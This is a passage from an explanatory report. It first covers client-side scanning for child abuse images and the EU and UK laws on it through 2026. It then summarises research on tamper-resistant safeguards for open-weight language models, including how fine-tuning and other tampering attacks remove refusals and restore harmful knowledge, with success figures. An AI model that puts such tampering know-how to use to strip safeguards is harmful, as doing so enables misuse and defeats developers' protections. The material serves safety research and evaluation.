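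According to Levy and Robinson, NCMEC sent 102,842 reports to the UK's National Crime Agency in 2021. Some were incomplete or turned out not to concern child abuse. The agency passed 20,038 of the reports, about 19%, to local police forces, where they started or contributed to investigations. That year, police arrested or formally interviewed more than 6,500 people over offences related to child abuse and safeguarded more than 8,700 children.

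A report can be accurate but contain too little information to identify anyone, and a company's own reviewers have usually removed many mistakes before reports reach NCMEC. The first of these figures is therefore not a false positive rate of 81%. The arrests include cases that began in other ways. Levy and Robinson wanted to show how many convictions came from individual reports, but lacked the data. The figures also cannot include the illegal images that scanning missed.

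They also come from companies that could read what their users sent. The EU's restored rules expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted messages (La Notizia, *Chat Control, oltre 400 esperti scrivono all'Ue*), so the next round of reports will not show how well scanning works on a phone either.

### People who do not want to be scanned

A determined user can avoid scanning without having to fool the hash, by running a version of the app with the scanner removed or using an app that never had one. Levy and Robinson expect offenders who trade images with each other to use altered apps, though they say there are ways to make this harder. But they point out that a child being groomed is very unlikely to have installed an altered app, so a scanner on the child's phone would still work whatever the adult had done to theirs.

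Many offenders may not bother to avoid scanning. Large platforms are publicly known to scan for abuse images, and companies still send NCMEC millions of reports a year. But the total exaggerates how careless offenders are. Levy and Robinson think many reports are about people without a sexual interest in children, who share a shocking picture out of disgust or as a misguided joke. Stopping them is worthwhile because every copy harms the child in the picture again, but it is little evidence that scanning would catch committed abusers. Some of those abusers might also behave differently on an encrypted app, which they may have chosen for privacy.

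Testing a hash therefore measures only one part of the detection rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of offenders stay on an app that scans and half of what they send is already on the list. If the scanner catches 76% of the listed images, as PhotoDNA did with near-duplicates at its stricter limit, it finds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.76, or about 23%, of what offenders send. A better hash would help less than it seems to, because it cannot raise the other two numbers.

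The value of a partial detection rate depends on the aim. Even a poor matcher can be enough to find people who share a lot of material. NeuralHash matched only about 35% of the near-duplicates, but if each match were independent, a person who sent 20 listed images would have a better than 99.9% chance of at least one match. To reach Apple's threshold of 30 matches, that person would need to upload about 85 listed images on average. But the errors may not be independent, since someone who alters every picture in the same way may escape detection every time. For the child in a picture, the aim is to stop the picture from circulating, so each missed copy is a failure. A partial rate is least useful against grooming, where there may be only one conversation and one chance to intervene.

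### The letter of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, as EU negotiators prepared to discuss a permanent law, hundreds of scientists published an open letter opposing the scanning of private messages. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* reported 594 signatures that day, and Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?* later reported 629. The signatories called hash-based detection "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". According to F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle*, they consider the situation for known material even worse than in their earlier letters, and warn that deliberate attacks could lead to false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people. For new material and grooming, TechRadar's *Chat Control* reported their view that nobody can currently build a reliable system "with error rates below a few percent". In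 the example above, a 2% error rate would mean about 20 million false flags a day.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British organisation that collects and confirms abuse images, had already answered objections of this kind. Its chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, had dismissed them as "misconceptions" about how detection works, TechRadar reported. In July Hannah Swirsky, its head of policy, had argued that the problem is too large for the kind of law the signatories want, which would allow the scanning only of individual suspects. This is a strong argument against relying on suspects alone, because scanning is one way police identify suspects. But it does not address the problem that, when scanning for new material, scanning more people also means wrongly flagging more of them.

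Levy and Robinson addressed accuracy in more detail in 2022. They accept that people can make innocent pictures that trigger a match, but ask what an attacker would gain by sending them to an enemy, since several independent checks stand between a match and the police. This is a good answer to the fear of mass prosecutions, since a reviewer who opens a picture of a dog will not report it. It is less reassuring about privacy, because on an encrypted service the reviewer can clear an innocent person only by looking at something that person sent in confidence.

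The signatories are right that independent tests do not support the old accuracy claims about detecting known images. But the best of those tests used celebrity portraits, and years of scanning on servers have not produced false accusations on the scale the signatories fear. A threshold like Apple's would also filter out isolated errors. The signatories have a stronger case on new images and grooming. The Canadian Centre has reasonably asked critics what their error estimates are based on, but a government that wants to search everyone's messages should have to supply the measurements itself. According to the signatories, neither the Commission nor anyone else has demonstrated a detector without these flaws.

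## Can scanning be confined to its stated purpose?

Apple's cryptography would have hidden every photo not on the list, whatever the list contained. Whether a scanner looks only for child abuse material therefore depends on who controls the list and the software, and on what others can make them do. Abelson and colleagues say a scanner needs limits on what it looks for, which parts of the device it can reach, and who chooses its targets and receives its alerts. They doubt that anyone could maintain those limits once the software is on every phone.

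### How the purpose could grow

Their argument starts with secrecy. The public cannot inspect the illegal pictures behind a list of CSAM hashes, and users cannot read the disguised list on their own phones. Even an official inspection could miss that someone had altered an abuse image until its hash also matched a photograph of, say, the Tiananmen Square protests. The inspector would see a genuine abuse image, but phones would match the protest photograph too. A classifier has no list to inspect, and whoever supplies its training pictures could teach it to react to something else as well.

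The scanning software is also hard to check, because owners can't inspect much of their phone's operating system. It could search far more than a server, which receives only what people send or upload, because a phone also holds notes and pictures that its owner never meant to share. Abelson and colleagues say that a small change of settings would let the software search these too, and that an update could extend the search from pictures to text, voice or video.

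What a scanner can reach depends on where it runs. If it is part of one messaging app, it can search only what passes through that app. If it is part of the operating system, it can monitor every app, and someone misusing it could record passwords or turn on the microphone. Apple's design was between the two and did not have unrestricted access to the phone.

The last step is a government order. According to Abelson and colleagues, the EU, the UK and Australia already had laws in 2021 under which they could order companies to redirect existing scanning tools. Some of the requests they expect sound reasonable. Courts might order phones to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners might then sue for the same treatment. NCMEC also looks for missing children, so it might come under pressure to add face recognition. In countries with weaker legal limits, the targets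 could include political activists and LGBTQ+ content. A foreign intelligence service might instead bribe or hack the people who maintain the list.

All of this is possible, but the argument needs evidence that it is likely. Abelson and colleagues point to Green Dam, software that China required on all new PCs from 2009. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them. Green Dam shows that a government can hide a political purpose behind a popular one, but it isn't an example of a narrow system being expanded, because the product already included the political search terms.

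The purposes of server-side scanning have also expanded, though in a milder way. When Facebook released PDQ in 2019, it offered the software for finding terrorist images as well as child abuse images. By 2020, the EU's discussions of client-side scanning also covered terrorism and organised crime. These extensions suggest that people find new uses for a working scanner, even in democracies. They were public and concerned serious crimes, so they are not examples of abuse.

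Abelson and colleagues accept that scanning on a server can be misused in the same way as scanning on a phone. But people can avoid a server's scan by not sending or uploading a file. If the scanner is on the phone, its current settings determine whether it also scans files that are never shared.

### Can anyone lock the list?

Apple's main protection was its requirement that each hash come from organisations under at least two governments. A government that wanted to find a protest photograph would have needed help from an organisation abroad. This rule is a good defence against one government or one corrupt employee acting secretly, but it is weaker against governments that cooperate or a law that orders Apple to drop it. Apple said in 2021 that it would refuse any demand to add other material, but a law could require it to comply.

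Cryptography can let users check some of these promises. Apple planned to publish a short fingerprint of the disguised list so that users could confirm they had the same list as everyone else. This check would have exposed a special list for one country, but not a bad entry on the shared list.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed protocols in which the provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the contents of the list without revealing them. Outside groups can then certify that they approve of the list. The provider can also prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is. It must eventually notify users of false matches.

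Such a proof could expose the Tiananmen trick, because the provider could not prove that the photograph's hash was missing, but only if somebody thought to ask about that photograph. Certification helps only if the outside groups doing it are independent and look carefully, and a proof about the current list does not cover later software updates. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer themselves say that technology alone cannot settle whether people should trust the list. Abelson and colleagues would want the original images, or a classifier's training data, opened to qualified outsiders who are willing to challenge what they find and are legally protected when handling illegal material.

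Human review is another check. A reviewer who expected an abuse image and found a protest photograph would not report it, so secretly adding the photograph to the database of abuse images would achieve little unless the reviewers cooperated. But if a country made the photograph illegal and ordered companies to report it, reviewers would have to confirm the match as part of their job.

Other surveillance tools have physical or legal limits. A speed camera watches one stretch of road. The equipment that lets police tap mobile networks supports only a limited number of taps at once, and each tap is supposed to have a court order. A 2019 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed a similar test for police access to phones, which a tool passes only if nobody could practically use it for mass surveillance. A scanner that police install on one suspect's phone with a warrant could pass,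 but according to Abelson and colleagues, one that comes with every phone fails, even if it stays switched off until a court authorizes its use.

Together, these safeguards could make it much harder to expand a scanner's scope in secret. They offer little protection if a parliament openly votes to expand it, so the wording and stability of the law matter at least as much as the cryptography.

### Does scanning before encryption break it?

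Supporters of client-side scanning say it leaves end-to-end encryption intact, because the app still encrypts the message and the company carrying it still cannot read it. Abelson and colleagues agree that this is technically true but call it "moot", because software has already searched the message. They consider scanning more intrusive than earlier proposals for encryption backdoors, which would have exposed people's communications but not files they had never sent.

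Much of the disagreement comes from using "encryption" to mean two different things. One is the mathematical step that locks a message, which scanning the message beforehand does not affect. The other is a guarantee that the company learns nothing about the content, which fails as soon as a phone reports a match. The second meaning is closer to what users expect and to Scheffler and Mayer's formal definition. A warning that stays on the phone leaves encryption intact under either meaning.

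Lawmakers have to choose between these meanings. A law that only forbids companies from breaking encryption may allow them to scan a message just before encrypting it.

### How Apple changed its mind

Apple announced its scanning plan in August 2021 and postponed it less than a month later, saying it would take more time because of feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers. By then, researchers had published attacks on NeuralHash. Abelson and colleagues criticise the plan at length but praise Apple for publishing the design and for the delay.

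In December 2022 Apple abandoned the plan, saying that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. At about the same time, it announced that users would be able to turn on end-to-end encryption for most of their iCloud data, including photos. Apple explained its decision more fully in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted it to resume the project. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's private files would give data thieves new openings, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search encrypted messages.

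In 2021 Apple had answered that last concern by promising to refuse such demands. Two years later it cited the same concern as a reason not to build the system. Apple knew the safeguards well and still chose not to rely on them. This doesn't prove that expansion was inevitable, and Apple, which markets its products as private, also had commercial reasons to drop an unpopular plan.

### The United Kingdom's power over private messages

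The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse content, including in private messages. Ofcom can also order the service to make its best efforts to develop or obtain such technology. For terrorist content, the power covers only public communications. The Act therefore limits what Ofcom can order a service to look for in private messages, but a later parliament could remove that limit by amending a few words.

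The Act does not exempt end-to-end encrypted services, and WhatsApp and Signal objected strongly during its passage through Parliament. Before issuing an order, Ofcom must get an expert's report and conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate. The technology must also meet accuracy standards approved by the government. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue an order only where technically feasible. This reassured some critics, but the power stayed in the Act.

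Ofcom began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024, more than a year after the Act became law. Ofcom cannot use the power until those standards are in place. The standards are hard to write because, given the earlier test results, one strict enough to protect private messages might exclude every detector of new material or grooming.

### The EU: from compulsory scanning to voluntary

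The European Commission proposed a permanent law on 11 May 2022. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, companies would first have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse on their services. If that was not enough, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order, which would require the company to search its users' content. An order could last up to 24 months for CSAM and 12 months for grooming, and it could apply to an end-to-end encrypted service. Client-side scanning was the obvious way for such a service to comply.

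In July 2022 the EU's data protection authorities warned that general access to the content of communications could violate the essence of the right to privacy. The European Parliament's negotiating position, settled on 22 November 2023, excluded end-to-end encrypted communications from detection orders.

The governments of the member states, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, took two more years to agree on a negotiating position. They considered limiting orders to high-risk services, and scanning on the device only with the user's consent, but neither idea won enough support. On 30 October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, proposed dropping compulsory orders and making voluntary scanning permanent. The governments agreed on a position on 26 November, according to the Council's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026).

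Euronews (2025) reported that the technology industry broadly welcomed the text, though one lobby group, CCIA Europe, stressed that the final law must keep encrypted communications confidential. Patrick Breyer called the text "a Trojan Horse" for making voluntary mass scanning permanent.

The term "voluntary" can be misleading here, because the company makes the choice for its users and can scan all of them. By 2026 Parliament wanted companies to be ordered to scan, but only particular users and only with a judge's approval. The Council preferred to let companies choose, partly so that they could keep searching widely. Parliament's version is tougher on companies but would expose far fewer people to scanning.

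The Council's own lawyers have doubts about its approach. According to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, they consider it unlawful to scan people's communications without suspicion but see no problem with voluntary searches of public content.

### The exemption that lapsed and came back

While these talks continued, companies relied on the temporary exemption from EU privacy law, which was due to expire on 3 April 2026. The Commission proposed extending it by two years. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that members wanted a shorter extension, until August 2027, and a narrower scope. The Brussels Times' *End of 'Chat Control'?* (2026) reported that Parliament wanted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and limit scanning to known material or to users flagged by the police. Most governments said these limits would make the rules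 ineffective. Talks on 12 and 16 March failed, Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March, and the exemption lapsed.

In June Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, called for another attempt. The Council then adopted a position on a proposal that Parliament had already rejected and sent it back for a second reading, a step that the Council said had no precedent.

The voting rules change at that stage. The Council's text stands unless an absolute majority of all members, then 360, votes to reject or amend it. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that 314 members voted to reject the text on 9 July and 276 voted against rejecting it. The opponents were 46 votes short of the required majority.

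| Date in 2026 | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Seek a shorter, narrower extension | 458 | 103 | 63 | Passed |
| 26 March | Accept the two-year extension | 228 | 311 | 92 | Failed |
| 9 July | Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | 17 | Failed, 360 needed |
| 9 July | Reject the text as amended | 276 | 286 | 30 | Failed |

These counts come from Parliament's records, including an earlier release for the vote of 11 March. Some secondary accounts, such as Mondaq's, give different dates and figures. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the vote was added late to the last session before the summer, when more than 100 members were absent. Under the second-reading rules, each absence had the same effect as a vote for the Council's text.

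Between the two July votes, Parliament did reach an absolute majority for one important change, excluding end-to-end encrypted messages from the exemption. The Council accepted the change and completed its approval on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The exemption now lasts until 3 April 2028.

Neither side got the result it wanted. More members had voted to reject the exemption than to keep it, and the Council had wanted the exemption to cover encrypted services. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) notes that the Council did not consider itself bound to accept the same exclusion in the permanent law.

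The final text of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) does not apply to messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" cover a message on the sender's phone before the app encrypts it, and "has been" covers one that the recipient's phone has decrypted. A simpler promise to protect encryption would leave both open to scanning. According to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, the previous exemption had allowed client-side scanning.

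The regulation also limits the scanning it allows to searches for child sexual abuse. Tools that scan text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to determine what a conversation is about. A person has to confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it, though the regulation does not require this for matches with known images. Companies must delete the data within 12 months and publish their error rates every year. These reports, the first of which are due about six months after the rules took effect, could fill some of the gaps in the Commission's earlier evaluations.

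Abelson and colleagues ask for limits of this kind, and a court can enforce them, but they are temporary. Within four months, the EU went from permitting client-side scanning to having no exemption, and then to an exemption that rules it out.

### The talks of December 2026

By June, negotiators on the permanent law had provisionally agreed that it would cover encrypted services but would not weaken or circumvent security measures, or oblige anyone to decrypt messages or create access to them. For a while, this seemed to settle the question of encryption, and *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* concluded that client-side scanning was probably off the table. That conclusion may have been too optimistic, because a ban on forcing companies to create access does not clearly stop them from choosing to scan.

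Talks on 29 September produced no agreement on scanning private messages. Ireland, which had taken over as chair of the Council, hoped to finish on 8 December. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, a leaked German government document said that Ireland was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of the political groups directly. Ireland denied having contacted the group leaders.

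Contexte, a French news service, then published Ireland's proposals for a final deal. According to the summary in heise online's *Chat scanning*, the proposals would make the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent. In return, Parliament would get the compulsory orders it wanted for private content. These orders would target individual users or specific parts of a service and cover both known and new abuse images. Negotiators would decide later whether to include grooming. Critics replied that Parliament had asked for targeted orders instead of mass scanning, and that the proposals would allow both.

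In the German Bar Association's reading, the proposals would also delete the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the voluntary rules, and so could allow companies to scan messages on users' phones before encrypting them. A company could choose to do this without being ordered to and without breaking any encryption, and courts would probably have to decide what counts as "breaking" it.

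The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the proposals. The final round of negotiations was then set for 8 December, and its outcome was uncertain. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, had predicted that judges would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance. If the negotiators fail to agree, the July rules, which exclude encrypted messages, will remain in force until April 2028.

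## Can safeguards be trained to survive changes to the weights?

Developers cannot update copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so researchers have tried to train safeguards that keep working after tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as a deliberate or accidental change to a model's weights or to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

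### What would count as success?

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer publishes a model with a safeguard, and then the attacker, who has full access to the weights but limited computing power, changes them. The developer wins if the published model is useful and its harmful ability is still low after the attack. The model has to be useful because otherwise the developer could win by replacing every weight with a random number.

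An attacker who removes a model's refusals still needs the model to work. If it can no longer answer a school chemistry question, the attacker has gained very little. A safeguard can therefore succeed by keeping harmful ability low, or by making the model lose its general abilities when someone tries to restore the harmful ones.

A claim that a model is tamper-resistant means little without the attacker's budget, which researchers usually state in steps of fine-tuning. In each step, a computer runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Tamirisa and colleagues gave most of their attackers 500 steps. They left out anyone able to use a large fraction of the computing used to train the original model, because that person could train a new model with no safeguards.

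### Why filters and refusals are not enough

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that a separate filter on requests and answers cannot stop malicious users who hold the weights, because they can run the model without it. Casper and colleagues still think filters are worth publishing alongside the weights, presumably for the many users who want them.

Refusals are part of the model itself, so the user can't leave them out. But a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and developers add refusals afterwards by training it not to reveal some of that knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid the refusals of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Ten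 examples cannot teach a model chemistry or programming, so the knowledge must already have been there, and the fine-tuning only had to remove the refusals.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which makes attacks part of the training. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In their main experiments, that safeguard scrambled the model's internal activations when it read texts on a restricted subject. TAR then repeats a cycle:

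1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning a temporary version of the model for 64 steps.
2. Measure how much harmful ability the attacked version has recovered.
3. Measure how well the model handles ordinary text without the attack.
4. Adjust the original weights to improve both results, discard the attacked version and start again.

In simplified notation, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

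*a* × average of *H*(attack(θ)) + *b* × *R*(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average covers the various attacks used in training. *H* is a penalty for harmful ability. *R* is a penalty for lost ordinary ability, which rises if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or its internal activations drift from their earlier values. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each penalty matters. Ordinary safety training would use *H*(θ), which penalises the harmful behaviour of the model as released, whereas TAR uses *H*(attack(θ)), which penalises the harmful ability the model would have after an attack.

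The choice of *H* mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, as Henderson and colleagues had in 2023 with an older type of language model. The errors rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack but then fell again, so an attacker only had to keep going. For restricted knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the model for assigning about equal probability to every possible next word when it read restricted material after an attack. With this choice of *H*, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its 64 steps.

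This training takes a lot of computing. The main experiments adjusted the original weights 750 times, which at one 64-step attack per adjustment requires 48,000 simulated steps. The researchers used several shortcuts to reduce the computation. They treated intermediate points of each attack as shorter attacks, so one simulation provided many attacks to train against. They also worked out which change would improve the attacked version of the model and applied it to the original, without calculating exactly how changing the original weights would alter the course of the attack. Even so, training a model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, took eight high-end processors, and the researchers list the computing needed to scale up as a limitation.

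### What TAR achieved at first

Tamirisa and colleagues measured harmful knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test harmless facts related to dangerous fields, as a proxy for the dangerous facts themselves. Guessing would give a score of 25%.

Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions, and TAR lowered this to 28.1%. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the score averaged 35.2%, much lower than the 61% to 66% for four other safeguards. But TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Giving the harm penalty less weight, with *a* set to 1 instead of 4, preserved more general knowledge but left the model easier to attack. The general score was then 62.5%, and the biosecurity score after attacks was 39.9%.

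TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model without TAR.

Protection also depended on which attacks the training simulated. The safeguard held for 500 steps although the simulated attacks lasted only 64, but it generalised less well to different kinds of attack. One type raised the biosecurity score to 58.7% when the researchers left it out of the training, compared with a score of 29.7% when they included it. They regard this as encouraging because it shows that a developer can patch a known weakness. But an attacker can still choose a method that the developer never simulated.

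### Other ways to resist fine-tuning

Self-destructing models, such as those produced by Henderson and colleagues' 2023 method, are meant to become useless when someone trains them to be harmful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a later version called SEAM, which ties harmful and ordinary abilities together so that they pull the weights in opposite directions. Training that improves the model's harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else.

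Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains the model so that its internal activations for harmful text look random. This is meant to leave little information that fine-tuning could use to restore harmful behavior. Latent adversarial training simulates attacks during training, as TAR does, but its attacks alter the model's internal activations instead of fine-tuning its weights. The model learns to behave safely despite these alterations.

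Early papers were often optimistic. The title of the 2024 paper on representation noising said that the method "effectively prevents" harmful fine-tuning. Later tests by other groups have produced much less favourable results for it and for most rival methods.

### What later tests found

TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had to revise some of their findings. In late 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a software bug had limited their tests to orders already used to train the model. After they fixed it, protection was consistent for 500 steps and varied beyond that. They also found restricted material in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and had to retrain their models.

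Che and colleagues then compared TAR and other methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct under six kinds of tampering. They measured general knowledge with a multiple-choice test and conversational ability with a test in which another model scores written answers out of ten.

| Safeguard | Biosecurity score before tampering | After the most effective tampering | General knowledge | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
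| None | 70% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
| Latent adversarial training, added to an unlearning method | 32% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

RepNoise and latent adversarial training left the model fluent, but tampering restored nearly all of the lost score. TAR resisted tampering about as well as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but the model could barely hold a conversation. They had checked the ordinary ability of their knowledge-restricted models with multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly without being able to write a coherent paragraph. A developer could not sell the model in the bottom row, so its resistance has little practical value.

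In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences while varying how far each training step moved the weights. With the smallest steps, the TAR model still scored close to chance on the biosecurity questions after 510 steps. With the largest, it passed 60% after about 66 steps. None of the ten defences held at every step size tested, so a developer who tests only one setting can report strong resistance that disappears at another. Rosati led this study and also worked on Che and colleagues' comparison. He had led the original work on representation noising, so he was helping to overturn his own earlier result.

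Kuo and colleagues found that simple methods without fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from models protected by TAR or SEAM to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. TAR held up better than SEAM, but they conclude that both safeguards leave in place much of the harmful knowledge learned in pretraining.

Casper and colleagues note that papers introducing new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at best. Examples and steps are different units, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. If each step used 32 examples, 300 steps would use 9,600. More troublingly, they find that defences that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

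### The TamperBench results

Much of the disagreement came from researchers choosing different attacks and different measures of success. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put every model through the same tests. They tried nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Two of the attacks used only harmless training data, to imitate accidental damage to safeguards. They ran 40 trials of each attack on each model to find the most damaging settings, for a total of 7,560 trials.

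A trial counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a demanding general knowledge test. This rule excludes trials in which an attack makes the model comply with every request but leaves it with very little knowledge. Without the limit, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful under one attack also cut its general knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. Answers score higher the more fully they comply and the more specific and convincing they are. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The TAR version scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model, but its general knowledge score before any attack was 0.18, compared with about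 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers that weren't in the requested format.

A score of 0.74 could come from vague compliance with nearly all requests, so it isn't the percentage of requests the model complied with. The grader also judges whether an answer is convincing, not whether its instructions would work. A small model can give a confident, detailed answer that is wrong, so the score is a better measure of whether the refusals survived than of how much danger the model adds. Tampering may not account for the whole score either, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

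The worst-case score also comes from the most damaging of 360 attempts, and a typical attempt would do less damage. That is a reasonable standard for open weights, though, because a real attacker can run the same search and keep the best result. A more serious limitation is that the 21 models have at most 8 billion weights and all of the defences rely on refusal. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion weights. Those attacks reached scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone does not seem to protect a model. They did not test models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

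Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences into three models, in case the published versions were unrepresentative. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ordinary ability. TAR reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

### Can a developer make retraining too slow?

TAR has to anticipate the attacker's methods. A more general approach would make further training difficult on any data. Rosati and colleagues focus on how sharply the error curves as the weights change. Each fine-tuning step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, but if the curve is sharp, a large step overshoots and increases the error, so training needs many small steps. If *L* measures the sharpest curvature, a safe step is about 1/*L* in size, and the researchers estimate that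 the number of steps grows with the square root of *L* in the best case and with its square in the worst.

Their method, SpecDef, increases the curvature without changing the model's answers. A toy model with two weights shows how this is possible. It multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. Making the first weight 1,000 times larger and the second 1,000 times smaller leaves the output at 6, because 2,000 × 0.003 = 6. But if a training step then adds 0.01 to the second weight, the output rises to 26, whereas the same step in the original model would have raised it only to 6.02.

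SpecDef does something similar to a few layers of a real model, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. It needs no simulated attacks and took under 15 seconds on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. When parts of five layers of Llama-3.1-8B were multiplied by 10,000, every attempt to retrain biosecurity knowledge collapsed, at every step size the researchers tried. Scores on general tests changed by at most one percentage point, even with much larger factors.

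SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A hospital or business could run the model but not adapt it, and adapting models is one of the main reasons people want open weights. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will slow only particular kinds of training.

They also proved a limit on their method. For a broad class of safeguards that work by slowing training, an attacker who understands the safeguard can restore normal speed by making the model larger. To cut the developer's factor from *M* to its *k*th root, the attacker must increase the model's size roughly in proportion to *k*. If the factor is one million, *k* = 2 reduces it to 1,000 and *k* = 6 to 10. The developer can add zeros to the factor with almost no effort, but in theory each extra zero adds only a fixed amount to the model size the attacker needs.

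In an experiment on a very small model, the resources needed rose somewhat faster than that. Undoing factors of 100,000, one million and ten million required models about four, six and ten times as large. Even the tenfold increase in size less than tripled the time for each training step, from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, a tenfold increase in size would shut out many people, though not a government or a large company.

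The proof depends on assumptions about how the network is built, and it covers only safeguards that work by slowing training. Rosati and colleagues argue that these include any method designed to make harmful training take as long as possible. They conclude that slowing training cannot provide security against a capable attacker, and suggest looking at specialised hardware and encryption instead.

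### What does a higher cost buy?

According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Weights are numbers, and whoever holds them can set them to any values, including those of a model that never had safeguards. A developer can only make those values expensive to find. The cost of training an equally capable model from scratch limits that expense, because nobody would pay more to remove a model's safeguards than to build a new model.

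The resistance researchers have shown so far is far below the maximum possible. Casper and colleagues point out that tampering with a model that can withstand thousands of training steps might still take only minutes and tens of dollars. Only one person has to pay, because that person can publish the altered weights. If tampering cost $10,000 and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be a dollar per person. A cost that would deter most individuals may therefore do little to reduce misuse once somebody has paid it.

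Making safeguards harder to remove is more useful against accidents, because a business that weakens a safeguard unintentionally isn't looking for a way around it. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity model on economics texts, its economics score rose by five points and its biosecurity score by only two. Hossain and colleagues tried a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, which is closer to careless data collection than to a determined attack. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this kind of attack, it cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and it failed against the full-strength attack on both models.

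This protection can also harm innocent users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a TAR model on data that includes some restricted material can ruin its performance, so a biology company would have to check its data carefully.

Attackers may be limited more by training data than by computing time. Removing refusals takes only examples of a model complying, but teaching a model a subject it does not know requires material that explains it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle collecting that material would be.

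## Can dangerous knowledge be removed after training?

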